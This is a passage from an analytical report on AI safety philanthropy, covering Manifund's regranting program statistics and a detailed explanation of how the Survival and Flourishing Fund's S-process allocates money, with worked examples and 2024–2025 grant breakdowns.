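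Small donors haven't filled the gap either. Manifund hoped that good regrants would encourage the public to add to regrantors' budgets, but in 2023 people overwhelmingly gave to particular projects instead. Becker saw only one person donate to budgets. The program therefore still relies on a few large donors, as the Future Fund relied on one. But Manifund normally pays its grantees within weeks, so fewer of them are left waiting for promised money.

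### How big the grants are, and who makes them

By July 2026 Manifund had recorded 331 regrants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. Its website lists all 146 grants, to 88 projects, from the latest cycle, which ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The figures below come from adding up that list, in which Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

The median grant was about $6,500 and the average $13,600. The smaller half of the grants made up a tenth of the money. Six grants exceeded $50,000, the top of Manifund's suggested range, and together made up a third of the money. The largest was Nanda's $200,000 grant to Forethought.

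These numbers make the projects look smaller than they were, because each regrantor's contribution counts as a separate grant. For example, AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of what AI can do, got $97,000 in seven payments from four people. Although one regrantor can approve a grant alone, about 65% of the money went to the 25 projects, out of 88, that more than one regrantor supported. Their opinions weren't fully independent, since regrantors read each other's comments and sometimes add money because someone they trust already has.

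Nanda gave away about $450,000 and Becker about $351,000, which together made up 40% of the total. Kidd gave the third-largest amount, $215,000, and made the most grants, 38. Nine others gave between $83,000 and $168,000 each, and two gave $100 each. By the concentration measure from the first section, the money was about as spread out as if eight people had given equal amounts.

Lisa Thiergart, Tamay Besiroglu and Longview's Aidan O'Gara were among the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025, but none of them has a grant on the list for that cycle. If O'Gara left the program or never used his budget, his case shows why Manifund wanted professional grantmakers, but not that they make different grants when they have the chance.

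### What kinds of work got the money

This split puts each of the 88 projects in a single category, based on its title and Manifund's short description. Conference travel and career support count as field-building, and films, journalism and explainers count as media. Some choices are debatable, and someone else could sort the projects differently enough to move several percentage points between rows.

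| Type of work | Projects | Money | Share | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 34 | $704,000 | 35% | Lyptus Research, $150,000 |
| Field-building | 22 | $452,000 | 23% | Lightcone Infrastructure, $135,000 |
| Strategy and governance | 5 | $407,000 | 21% | Forethought, $365,000 |
| Media and public communication | 9 | $333,000 | 17% | A feature film about AI, $100,000 |
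| Other | 18 | $88,000 | 4% | A YouTube channel on progress studies, $20,000 |

Within technical research, about $199,000 went to evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave. Another $130,000 went to theory, most of it for work on how AI systems should reason about other agents that they can't communicate with or affect. A further $192,000 went mostly to studies of how training shapes a model's behaviour, attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and methods for keeping AI under human control. Lyptus, a new group in Sydney, received $150,000 in general support. Interpretability received about $33,000, less than 2% of all the money in the cycle.

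The interpretability figure is surprising, because Nanda leads a team in that field and gave away more money than any other regrantor. About 70% of his total went to Forethought, a blogging fellowship and advice for philanthropists. He wrote that existing funders had overlooked the fellowship. He may have left interpretability to other funders because he was looking for work they had missed, in which case regrantors' research areas are a poor guide to what they will fund.

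Without the funding for Forethought, which five regrantors supported, strategy and governance would fall from 21% of the money to about 2%. In a scheme of this size, a few decisions can greatly change how the money is divided among areas. The "other" row includes small sums for organ donation, animal welfare and a pilot study on reducing the need for sleep, which shows how much discretion regrantors have.

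The mix may also have changed since 2023, when Manifund labelled about 76% of the money on its site as technical AI safety and 5% as AI governance. Those labels overlap, and some projects labelled technical were probably training programs, which the table counts as field-building. But technical research and field-building together make up only 58% of the latest cycle, so the mix probably did shift somewhat towards strategy and media.

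### The plan for 2026

Manifund wants at least $2 million for 2026, which would pay for another program of about the same size. Ten to fifteen regrantors would start with $100,000 each and get more if they made exciting grants. With $5 million, Manifund would give $200,000 each to fifteen regrantors with a good record and $50,000 each to twenty others. These budgets total $4 million, leaving about $1 million, presumably for increases during the year.

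In a later post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund lists 34 people and says it would love to give each of them $50,000 if it raises $2 million. That is more than twice as many regrantors as in its original plan for that sum, each with half as much money. Many had agreed to take part, but Manifund wasn't yet sure about others.

Manifund also wants some regrantors to use their own money. Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate can join, choose the grants and leave the legal work and payments to Manifund. It especially wants staff at AI companies, who it says have long had good taste in projects and now also have the money. It would ask them to cover part of their budgets, and has already tried this with a small grants program run by Leo Gao.

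People who give away only their own money are donors using a payment service, rather than regrantors in the usual sense. They would make the program less dependent on any single donor. But many would have made their money from the same few AI companies, so a fall in those companies' value could shrink many budgets at once.

Manifund doesn't appear to have announced how much it has raised for 2026. When it published the list of names, it still described the first $2 million as money it hoped to get.

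### A part-timer's first $100,000

When donors ask why they should trust part-timers instead of full-time grantmakers, Manifund mainly answers that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k".

The argument relies on diminishing returns. Grantmakers try to fund the best projects first, so someone who gives away $30 million a year ends up funding projects that barely seemed worth it. A part-timer with $100,000 can stop after a few favourites. If the professional's best grants do ten units of good per dollar and the last ones do three, a part-timer whose best grants do five is a worse judge but still does more good with $100,000 than the professional does with the last $100,000.

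This only works if the part-timer's favourite projects are ones the professional has missed or can't fund. Manifund therefore asks for "local" grants, meaning ones that come from a regrantor's own contacts.

Becker's experience partly supports this. He expected his large professional network to be his advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking it for suggestions, and one more came from something he already knew privately. But he was the first donor to nearly all of his grantees, and most of them later got significant funding from others. He seems to have found projects that other funders hadn't reached, though mostly not through his network.

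Regrantors also have to choose from the projects they can find, and some have drifted towards well-known organisations. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming (secretly working against the people who oversee them). He had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, but his largest grant, $25,000, went to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue. He acknowledged that this wasn't the kind of project he had meant to support. Two other regrantors defended their own grants to Lightcone by saying that it struggles to get money from the usual funders. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't depend on special knowledge, since Lightcone is one of the best-known organisations in the field.

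The argument also assumes that the professional's last $100,000 does less good than the rest, which isn't obvious. If Coefficient is short of grantmakers rather than good projects, as Muehlhauser argued, its last grant of the year may do nearly as much good as its first. But then an extra $100,000 might sit unspent, and a part-timer would only need to do more good with it than Coefficient would by spending it later.

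The argument is weakest when regrantors get large budgets. Becker expects the value of grants to fall faster for one regrantor than for a central organisation, because a single person hears about fewer projects, which makes their early grants look unusually good. In the latest cycle, about 41% of the money was given after each regrantor's first $100,000. Becker himself gave more than $300,000.

Part of the 2026 plan fits the argument well, because twenty new regrantors with $50,000 each would all be spending their first dollars. The $200,000 budgets for proven regrantors need to be justified differently, on the grounds that people who have found good projects before will keep finding new ones quickly enough not to run out.

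## How does the S-process turn several people's judgments into grants?

Manifund argues for part-time grantmakers on the grounds that a grantmaker's last dollar does less good than the first. SFF built its software around the same idea. Each recommender draws a curve for every project, showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the project already has, and the software divides the money by comparing points on the curves. Each curve is a marginal value function, which SFF calls a "marginal utility function".

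According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed the procedure with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. The "simulation" in the name refers to its app, where funders and recommenders can try different ways of dividing the money and see who would get what before anyone pays.

The fullest public description of a round comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was one of six recommenders in the second round of 2021, which gave away $9.6 million. SFF has since added to the procedure, but its own shorter descriptions match the core of his.

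### Getting into a round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. A recommender can also add an application without one, but this rarely happens.

The Speculators who make these grants had a combined budget of about $20 million in early 2025, up from $4 million when the program started, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025). A Speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, or wait until two weeks after the round's deadline to see who else has applied.

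The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) subtracts any Speculation Grants an organisation has already received from the amount the round recommends and pays the remainder, or nothing if the early grants were larger. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes a policy group in each situation. The Future Society had received $10,000 and was recommended for $336,000, so it was due another $326,000. The Secure AI Project had received $520,000 and was recommended for $383,000, so it kept the $520,000 and got nothing more.

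SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget after the round, depending on how highly the recommenders rate the grants. It calls the pending adjustment an "impact future", after the financial contracts whose value depends on a later price. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to the Beta Institute. After the round, the software values those dollars relative to the best-spent dollar of Tallinn's money, which counts as 1. Suppose this makes the $50,000 worth $33,000. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the Speculators' budgets in total, here three times the combined value of their grants. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. At that multiple, she breaks even if her dollars are worth, on average, a third of the best one. If Alice is also a recommender in the round, the software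 leaves her numbers out.

This rewards Speculators for predicting what the recommenders will like, much as the FTX fund paid regrantors partly for finding projects that its staff later supported. SFF points out that Alice is free to back projects she expects the recommenders to undervalue, but her budget will shrink if she does. The reduction can be small, since The Future Society needed only $10,000 to get into the round, which is 2.5% of a typical $400,000 budget. A Speculator with unusual tastes can therefore put many unusual applications in front of the recommenders.

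One applicant to the 2026 round argued in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) that recommenders can also take an early grant as a sign that somebody knowledgeable has vetted the project. Nearly every application they evaluate has an early grant, so it can't be a strong sign unless they consider its size or who gave it. The applicant got more practical help from a recommender who read the project description before the deadline and called it too abstract. SFF lets applicants edit the form after submitting it, so the applicant rewrote the description.

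### From the first meeting to the locked numbers

The funder chooses the recommenders, who look over the list of applicants and declare any conflicts of interest. In Mowshowitz's round, the group voted on each declared conflict at the first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation, but had to stay out of the discussion and couldn't fund it. Mowshowitz had to stand aside on Lightcone, and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

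Conflict-of-interest rules matter more in the S-process than on a committee that votes, because a project may need only one keen supporter and the rules may exclude that person. Mowshowitz thought the damage was usually limited, because other recommenders often stepped in.

The recommenders then entered a first set of curves, read further and in some cases called the applicants. The software showed where they disagreed, and at the second meeting they voted on which projects to discuss. They could change their curves until late in the third meeting, when SFF locked the numbers. Under the 2026 rules, the deadline for changes is still the end of the last meeting.

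Before the lock, recommenders could see roughly what the final grants would be and how changing their numbers would alter them. Mowshowitz found this a temptation, because by that stage people mostly worked on numbers that might affect a grant and could easily see how a slightly less honest number would produce a better result. He thought everyone, himself included, had tried to resist.

SFF lets funders depart from the locked numbers by making grants the process didn't endorse or turning down ones it did. In recent rounds, Tallinn has made some final adjustments after the simulation. The total isn't fixed in advance either. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records that the first round of 2023 gave away $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. Recommenders who object to a grant can have SFF mark it with an asterisk in the published list, but the organisation still gets the money.

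### Drawing a curve

In 2021 the app asked for three things about each project:

- the value of the first dollar
- the last useful dollar, meaning the amount beyond which more money would do no good
- the shape of the curve between those two points

The app drew the value of each additional dollar to a project as a straight line unless the recommender changed the shape. If the first dollar is worth 6 and the last useful dollar is the 200,000th, the next dollar is worth 3 after $100,000 and nothing after $200,000. In general, if the first dollar is worth v and the last useful dollar is the Cth, the next dollar is worth v × (1 − x/C) once the project has x dollars. Bending the line outwards keeps the value high for longer and then makes it drop quickly.

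These values have no fixed unit. A recommender who doubles every number changes nothing, because the software only compares that person's projects with each other. The ratios between projects do matter. Mowshowitz thought honest ratios should often be enormous, since some projects might do a hundred times as much good per dollar as others. But nobody entered ratios that large. Instead, people in effect ranked the projects and spaced them out moderately.

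That habit spreads the money more widely. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to one project at 10, with the value falling steadily to zero at $100,000, and the first dollar to another project at 6. The recommender starts to fund the weaker project once the better one has $40,000, because the better one's next dollar is then also worth 6. If the recommender had written 600 instead of 10, the better project would get $99,000 before the weaker one got anything.

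The list of projects also includes "hold", which means keeping the money for a later round. Recommenders compare it with the other projects, and when nothing on the list beats it, the money goes back to the funder. Mowshowitz reported that any one of the six recommenders, given the whole $9.6 million, would have returned a substantial part of it, but together they spent almost all of it. Each had a smaller share, so a recommender could finish allocating it long before reaching projects that seemed worse than waiting.

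### Handing out the money

The software distributes the money in steps of $1,000. At each step, it picks the recommender to whom the funder most values giving the next dollar, and then the project to which that recommender most values giving it. After moving both a little way down their curves, it repeats the process.

The funder therefore draws curves too, one for each recommender, showing how much good the funder expects from the next dollar that person directs. If the curves are identical, the recommenders take turns. If the funder trusts one recommender more, that person gets more turns. Suppose the funder values the first dollar at 10 through recommender A and at 8 through recommender B, and both values fall in a straight line to zero at $200,000. Out of a total of $200,000, A directs about $111,000 and B about $89,000, at which point the next dollar through either is worth 4.4. In Mowshowitz's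 round, the recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

Each recommender's curve accounts for what a project has already received from the others. So a recommender's favourite project may be fully funded before their turn comes, which can make their own grants look odd.

This is champion-based allocation, in which a project gets money if one decider is keen on it, even if the others are not. SFF says the system favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". The curves cannot go below zero, so the software treats a recommender who thinks a project is harmful the same as one who thinks it is useless.

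### An example with three projects

Suppose recommenders A and B are considering three projects, P, Q and R. Both think P's first dollar is worth 6 and that P could use up to $200,000. A thinks Q's first dollar is worth 10 and that Q could use up to $100,000, while B thinks Q is worthless. Their views of R are the reverse. All the curves are straight lines, and each recommender has $100,000 to direct.

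A starts with Q and B starts with R. Once Q has $40,000, its next dollar is worth 6 to A, the same as P's first, and B reaches the same point with R. From then on, both of them divide their money between P and their own favourite, so that the next dollar is worth the same in either place. Call that value m at the moment the money runs out. Working back along the lines, the projects have received:

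- P: $200,000 × (1 − m/6)
- Q and R: $100,000 × (1 − m/10) each

The three grants must add up to $200,000, so 400,000 − 53,333m = 200,000 and m = 3.75. P gets $200,000 × 0.375 = $75,000, and Q and R get $100,000 × 0.625 = $62,500 each. Each recommender spends $62,500 on their favourite and $37,500 on P.

Suppose a single recommender, whose curves are the average of A's and B's, directs the whole $200,000. P's first dollar is still worth 6, but Q's and R's are each worth 5, the average of 10 and 0. The condition becomes 400,000 − 73,333m = 200,000, so m is about 2.73. P gets about $109,000, and Q and R get about $45,500 each.

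With only $30,000 to give out, the two rules produce completely different results. When A and B take turns, each gives $15,000 to a favourite whose next dollar is still worth 8.5, and P gets nothing. The averaged recommender gives all $30,000 to P, whose next dollar is then worth 5.1, just above the 5 that the first dollar to Q or R would be worth.

| Total budget | Who decides | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
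| $200,000 | A and B in turn | $75,000 | $62,500 | $62,500 |
| $200,000 | One averaged recommender | $109,000 | $45,500 | $45,500 |
| $30,000 | A and B in turn | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $30,000 | One averaged recommender | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $30,000 | A, B and an averaged recommender in turn | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Taking turns funds P only when the total budget exceeds $80,000, and averaging funds Q and R only when it exceeds about $33,000. Above $80,000, both rules fund all three projects and differ only in the amounts.

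At either budget, A and B would both prefer the averaged result. By A's own numbers, the $200,000 does about 4% more good under averaging, and by symmetry the same is true for B. When they take turns, each counts what P is worth to them and ignores what it is worth to the other. Economists call this the public goods problem, in which things that several people value get too little money if each person pays separately. Mowshowitz proposed a remedy that would help here, in which SFF would first fund the organisations that most recommenders would support if each gave out the whole budget alone, then divide the rest among the recommenders.

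Averaging also has a weakness, because the grants depend on the scale of each person's numbers. If A multiplied every value by ten, taking turns would give the same grants as before, but the averaged recommender would give about $125,000 to P, $75,000 to Q and nothing to R, even though A's ranking hadn't changed.

Taking turns doesn't completely prevent tactical behavior either. A might claim to see no value in P, hoping that B will fund it. In the example, P would then get about $46,000 instead of $75,000, and the grants as a whole would be worth about 6% less by A's true valuations. Understating P's value only slightly would help A, but by less than 1%.

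The funder's trust in each recommender can also have little effect on the grants. If A directs $111,000 and B $89,000, as in the earlier example, P, Q and R still get $75,000, $62,500 and $62,500, because A pays for more of P and B for less. The grants change only when A or B has less than $62,500, which leaves nothing for P. In a real round, the funder's curves matter more when recommenders agree less about projects.

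Because the software keeps the curves, SFF can rerun a round with a different budget. In the example, another $50,000 would put $31,250 into P and $9,375 into each of the others. SFF does this to help other donors. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* shows what the process would have funded next in simulated scenarios, including one with an extra $5 million.

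### Why it pays to ask for more

Mowshowitz listed ten things an organisation should do to get money from the S-process, whether or not he approved of them. The first was to apply, and the second was "Ask for lots of money."

He complained about the straight line. If he entered $1 million as an organisation's last useful dollar, the dollar after $500,000 still counted as half as good as the first. If an organisation asked for $100,000 and had no use for more, the line fell so fast that it was hard to give the organisation even that much.

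The formula behind the example supports his point. A project's grant is L × (1 − m/v), where L is the estimated amount beyond which more money would be of no use, v is the value of the project's first dollar, and m is the value of the last dollar granted before the money runs out. For given v and m, the grant is therefore proportional to L.

Suppose Q's founders persuade A that they could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, and A changes nothing else. A's line for Q now falls half as fast, and A's whole $100,000 goes to Q, where the next dollar would still be worth 5. B is now P's only funder and gives it about $46,000 and R about $54,000. Q gains $37,500 without being any better. R loses nearly $9,000, although neither recommender has changed their mind about R.

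Convincing A that Q is a better project would help Q less. If A doubled the value of Q's first dollar from 10 to 20 and left the limit at $100,000, Q would get about $79,000.

How much the recommenders like a project matters even less when money is plentiful. If the money ran out when the next dollar was worth 0.6, P would get 90% of the amount it could use and Q 94%, although A values Q's first dollar far more. If it ran out when the next dollar was worth 5, P would get 17% and Q 50%. Mowshowitz thought that his round had more money than good places to put it, partly because early investors in cryptocurrency had become rich. He described the test as mostly pass or fail, with organisations that passed getting roughly what they could plausibly spend.

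Recommenders could correct for this by changing the shape of the curve. A strongly bent curve lets a recommender give an organisation nearly all of the $200,000 it can use and then stop. But Mowshowitz felt that choosing an extreme shape to get a particular grant was a hack, and rather dishonest if one took the inputs seriously. It was easier to accept a story about what the organisation would do with $400,000, which might be only that it wouldn't need to raise money next year. The organisation would then probably get its $200,000 and much more.

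He worried that organisations feel pressure to spend money they have said they can use, and that spending a lot makes it easier to raise more. Recommenders in his round told a few grantees not to hurry, but he didn't know whether this worked.

Asking for more money doesn't always help. The organisation needs a credible plan for the money, and Mowshowitz thought an organisation was more likely to get something if it asked for less. A recommender who knows about the problem can also discount a large request. His account is one participant's view of one round, but the distortion follows from the straight line, not from his impressions.

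Mowshowitz wrote at the time that SFF was planning an update to let recommenders enter any curve that never rises. They could then draw a line that stays high up to $200,000 and drops to zero, which would remove the distortion. They would still have to judge how much an organisation can use, and they learn that mostly from the organisation. It isn't clear whether SFF made the change. Its 2024 advertisement for an engineer to improve the software doesn't mention the shape of the curves, and neither does its announcement of the 2025 results, which described the app as still in development.

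### Tracks and the averaged recommender

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, with three recommenders each, to the six-recommender Main Track (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The Freedom Track is for uses of AI that strengthen people's freedom and prevent concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track is for uses of AI that help disadvantaged people. Applicants can flag their project for either one, but recommenders in every track can fund any eligible application. A project's total is the sum of what the tracks recommend.

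The tracks don't have separate, fixed budgets. SFF expected the Freedom recommenders to direct $2–4 million in 2025, and they directed $14 million. The 2024 announcement doesn't explain whether money that one track gives a project lowers the project's value in the others. If it doesn't, a project that appeals to several tracks could get more than any single recommender thought it could use. The three theme rounds SFF added in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, are more clearly separate, with their own applicants and recommenders.

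In 2024 SFF also introduced a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone's. Unlike the averaged recommender in the example, it takes its turn alongside the real people instead of replacing them. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19 million recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million of the $34.3 million in 2025, or about a tenth each year. In 2025 SFF weighted the average to give each recommender equal influence, which should stop anyone from dominating it by entering bigger numbers.

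This extra seat helps projects that several recommenders like but none strongly favours. In the example with $30,000, A, B and the averaged recommender would each direct $10,000, and P, Q and R would each get $10,000. With $200,000, the extra seat would make no difference, because A and B would respond by spending less on P. The seat matters most when there is too little money for the real recommenders to fund more than their favourites.

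### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which SFF's funder pays only if other donors give too. The applicant chooses a deadline and a matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each dollar other donors give. With a pledge of $100,000 at a rate of 2, the organisation must raise $50,000 from other donors to collect the full amount.

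The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wants other donors to give more and its grantees to depend less on SFF. Its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* also lists the goal of deferring somewhat to other donors on how much a grantee should receive. That should help with inflated requests, since an organisation that exaggerates what it can use must also persuade somebody else to pay.

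In 2025, applicants had another reason to accept a pledge, because the software raised their evaluations if they did. The increase reflected the outside money they would have to bring in. At a rate of 0.25, each dollar from SFF comes with four from other people, so a pledge can look much more valuable per SFF dollar than an ordinary grant.

Of the 29 organisations that received pledges in that round, 22 had chosen a rate of 1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already received $215,000 of its recommended funding in Speculation Grants, and the remaining $1.39 million was a pledge. To collect the full pledge, it had to raise the same amount from others by the end of the year. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 0.25, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000.

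Organisations would need to raise about $15.4 million in outside money to collect the whole $8.83 million in pledges, calculated by dividing each pledge by its rate. Four organisations with a rate of 0.25 account for $9.1 million of that. The software's boost is fair only if the pledge persuades people to give who otherwise wouldn't. A well-known organisation that expects to raise a few million dollars anyway can safely choose a low rate, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the money it raises is new.

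In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 recommender liked the idea of matching but called SFF's version of it "a mess". SFF explained the details to recommenders only at the very end. The writer guessed that most of them didn't really understand how matching worked, and that the recommended grants therefore wouldn't reflect their views. Recommenders who don't know that the software will raise a project's value can't allow for it when they draw the curve.

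## Does funding by the keenest recommender reach projects that an average would miss?

In Mowshowitz's 2021 round, the six recommenders together spent nearly all of the $9.6 million, though any one of them, given the whole sum, would have returned a good part of it. If all six had drawn identical curves, the software would have stopped at the same point as it would have for one recommender and returned the same amount, so the extra spending must have come from their disagreement.

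Some of that disagreement may have been about amounts. If one recommender thinks a group can use $200,000 and another thinks $1 million, the second keeps giving after the first has stopped. The group gets more money, but no additional project gets funded. Mowshowitz's account doesn't separate larger grants from funding for additional projects.

Money has also become much scarcer since then. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) counted more than twice as many applications as in 2021 and thought they were consistently better. He expected to run out of money while still choosing among projects he was eager to fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that many good applicants were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them.

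In 2021, funding by the keenest recommender mostly led to spending money that would otherwise have gone back to the funders. When many good projects compete, it determines which ones get no funding. Taking turns and averaging chose entirely different projects in the $30,000 example, which suggests that the two rules differ most under such competition. In 2024, Mowshowitz advised applicants that "what mostly matters is finding a champion".

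By then SFF had also improved the app so that recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces. They could give an organisation's first $100,000 a very high priority and the rest almost none. Mowshowitz thought that asking for more money still helped on average, though less than before, and that it had backfired with at least one recommender.

### The 2025 grants by source

For each project, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists how much came from each track and how much from the averaged recommender. It doesn't list individual recommenders' grants, so the amounts per person below come from simple division.

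| Who directed the money | 2024 total | 2024 per person | 2025 total | 2025 per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $11.78M | $1.96M | $14.97M | $2.50M |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $3.29M | $1.10M | $13.99M | $4.66M |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2.26M | $0.75M | $1.80M | $0.60M |
| Averaged recommender | $1.69M | | $3.58M | |
| All | $19.01M | | $34.33M | |

In 2025 the average Freedom recommender directed nearly twice as much as the average Main recommender and almost eight times as much as the average Fairness recommender. The Freedom Track exceeded SFF's $2–4 million estimate mostly because Tallinn trusted its three recommenders so much, and the excess doesn't show that projects about freedom had become more popular. Applications that had flagged freedom as a theme received $11.82 million from all sources, so the Freedom recommenders must have directed at least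 $2.2 million to projects that hadn't flagged it.

Of the 88 grants on the 2025 list, 57 included no money from the averaged recommender. Those 57 totaled $16.8 million, or 49% of the money. Thirty grants were funded entirely by a single track: 17 by Freedom, 10 by Main and 3 by Fairness. These were mostly small, with a median of about $100,000, and made up 13% of the total. Another 16 grants got at least 90% of their money from one track. Together, these 46 grants made up 42% of the round.

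Some of the largest grants are among them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got $1.56 million from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the averaged recommender. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, got $1 million from Freedom and $12,000 from Main. By contrast, SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, got $1.42 million from Main and $77,000 from Freedom.

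These figures may exaggerate how often one group of enthusiasts funded projects that everyone else had passed over. Each track is three or six people who talk to each other, so a grant from one track may have had several supporters. In MIRI's case, two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the organization and couldn't have funded it under the conflict rules Mowshowitz described. The gap between the tracks may therefore be due as much to these conflicts of interest as to different opinions of MIRI.

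### Why a project everyone likes can get nothing from the average

When the averaged recommender's turn comes, a project may already have enough money that giving it another dollar looks less valuable than giving that dollar elsewhere.

In the earlier example with projects P, Q and R, A loves Q, B loves R, and both quite like P. Suppose the budget is $200,000, and A, B and the averaged recommender each direct a third of it, about $66,700. A puts $62,500 into Q and the remaining $4,200 into P, and B does the same with R and P. The averaged recommender values P's first dollar at 6 and Q's and R's at 5, so it starts with P. Meanwhile A and B are funding Q and R, so the averaged recommender spends its whole share on P.

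A published list would show a zero from the averaged recommender for both Q and R, because a keener recommender had already funded each of them. If the averaged recommender had directed all $200,000, it would have given each about $45,500.

Something similar probably explains many of the 57 zeros. Eleven of those projects received $500,000 or more, $9.6 million in total, and the averaged recommender may have seen no need to add to their grants. The other 46 are better candidates for projects that an average would have missed, but many are small organisations that may have needed no more than a $100,000 grant.

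The averaged recommender was the largest source of money for five projects, including FAR.AI, an alignment research group ($676,000 of $919,000), the Centre for the Governance of AI ($431,000 of $756,000) and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($402,000 of $783,000). These look like projects that many recommenders liked and few put first, but they may just be the good projects that were still short of money after the other recommenders had chosen.

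These counts were not stable between 2024 and 2025. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2024 list, 37 of 80 projects (46%) got nothing from the averaged recommender, compared with 65% in 2025. That rise suggests champions mattered more in 2025, but grants that depended entirely on one track fell from 34% of the money to 13%, which suggests they mattered less. SFF changed how it weighted the average between the two rounds, and recommenders paid much less attention to track boundaries in 2025. Either change could have moved the counts even if everyone's preferences among projects stayed the same.

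The choice of rule could also have affected only a limited number of projects. SFF put the number of proposals in the 2025 round at about 120, so roughly three in four of the proposals that reached the recommenders got something. Speculators had already made most of the yes-or-no decisions by choosing which applicants got early grants. The recommenders mainly decided how much each project received.

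The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could test this directly and easily, because it has the curves and its software could let the averaged recommender allocate the whole $34.33 million, then list the projects that would lose their funding. The closest existing test is its simulation of another $5 million, which lists about $4.85 million in extra grants. Only about a fifth of that would go to charities missing from the original list: $580,000 to a project paid through Manifund's charity, $360,000 to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and $20,000 to a third. With another $15 million, their share falls to about a tenth. These shares could be somewhat low, because a new project with a familiar fiscal sponsor would be counted as an existing grantee. Even so, the bigger budgets seem to have mostly made existing grants larger.

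### Unusual projects in the list

Funding by the keenest recommender should help most with work that a few people admire and most find baffling. In AI safety, the standard example is agent foundations. Seven of the 2025 grants, totaling $1.67 million, went to research in or close to this area, including grants to the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and the independent researchers John Wentworth and James Payor.

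The averaged recommender supplied 21% of the money for this work, twice its share of the round as a whole. If averaging disadvantaged such work, that recommender should have supplied very little. Its share is still 17% when two related projects that it barely funded or ignored, the Topos Institute and Live Theory, are included.

One explanation is that a project can have the highest average without majority support, if a few recommenders value it highly enough and the competing projects are weak enough. If three of twelve recommenders value a project's first dollar at 10 and the other nine value it at 0, the average is 2.5, which beats a project that all twelve value at 2. The 2025 panel may also have been unusually friendly to this work, since two panel members lead MIRI, which spent years on agent foundations.

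Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, received $667,000 even though its grant has two of SFF's asterisks, which means that at least two recommenders publicly disowned it. The Main Track provided $559,000 and the averaged recommender provided $108,000. A rule requiring everyone's consent would have blocked the grant, but averaging didn't because the curves can't go below zero.

The best evidence of reach comes from the 2024 Fairness Track. Seven recipients got money only from that track, totaling $1.45 million, or 64% of everything its recommenders directed. They included university research groups at Brown, Berkeley, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt. None of the seven had received a Speculation Grant, although 71 of the other 73 recipients had. Most likely a recommender added them to the round directly, so they avoided both the usual filter and the need for wide support.

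Neither the Speculators nor the nine recommenders in the other tracks had backed these groups. Some of the nine might have funded them if the Fairness recommenders hadn't already done so, but the lack of early grants from the Speculators makes that less likely. SFF's decision to reserve three seats for people who care about fairness deserves at least part of the credit, since keen recommenders can only fund such work if they have a seat.

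The effect didn't last. None of the seven appears on the 2025 list, though some may not have applied again. The Fairness recommenders directed less money in 2025 than in 2024, and only three projects depended on them alone.

### How much changes from one panel to the next

If grants depend on who happens to be keen, a new set of recommenders should produce a noticeably different list. Matching names across the 2024 and 2025 lists gives 35 organisations that received money in both years. They received 59% of the 2024 money and 62% of the 2025 money. The other 52 entries on the 2025 list are new, and their grants averaged about $250,000, compared with roughly $600,000 for the returning organisations.

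So the two lists share a stable core, and many smaller recipients come and go. The amounts within the core changed a great deal:

| Recipient | 2024 grant | Largest source | 2025 grant | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | Main | $772,000 | Main |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | Main | $565,000 | Main |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | Freedom | $2,035,000 | Main |
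| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | Freedom | $1,635,000 | Main |
| SecureDNA | $128,000 | Main | $1,500,000 | Main |
| The Future Society | $97,000 | Averaged recommender | $336,000 | Freedom |
| MIRI | $54,000 | Freedom | $1,607,000 | Freedom |

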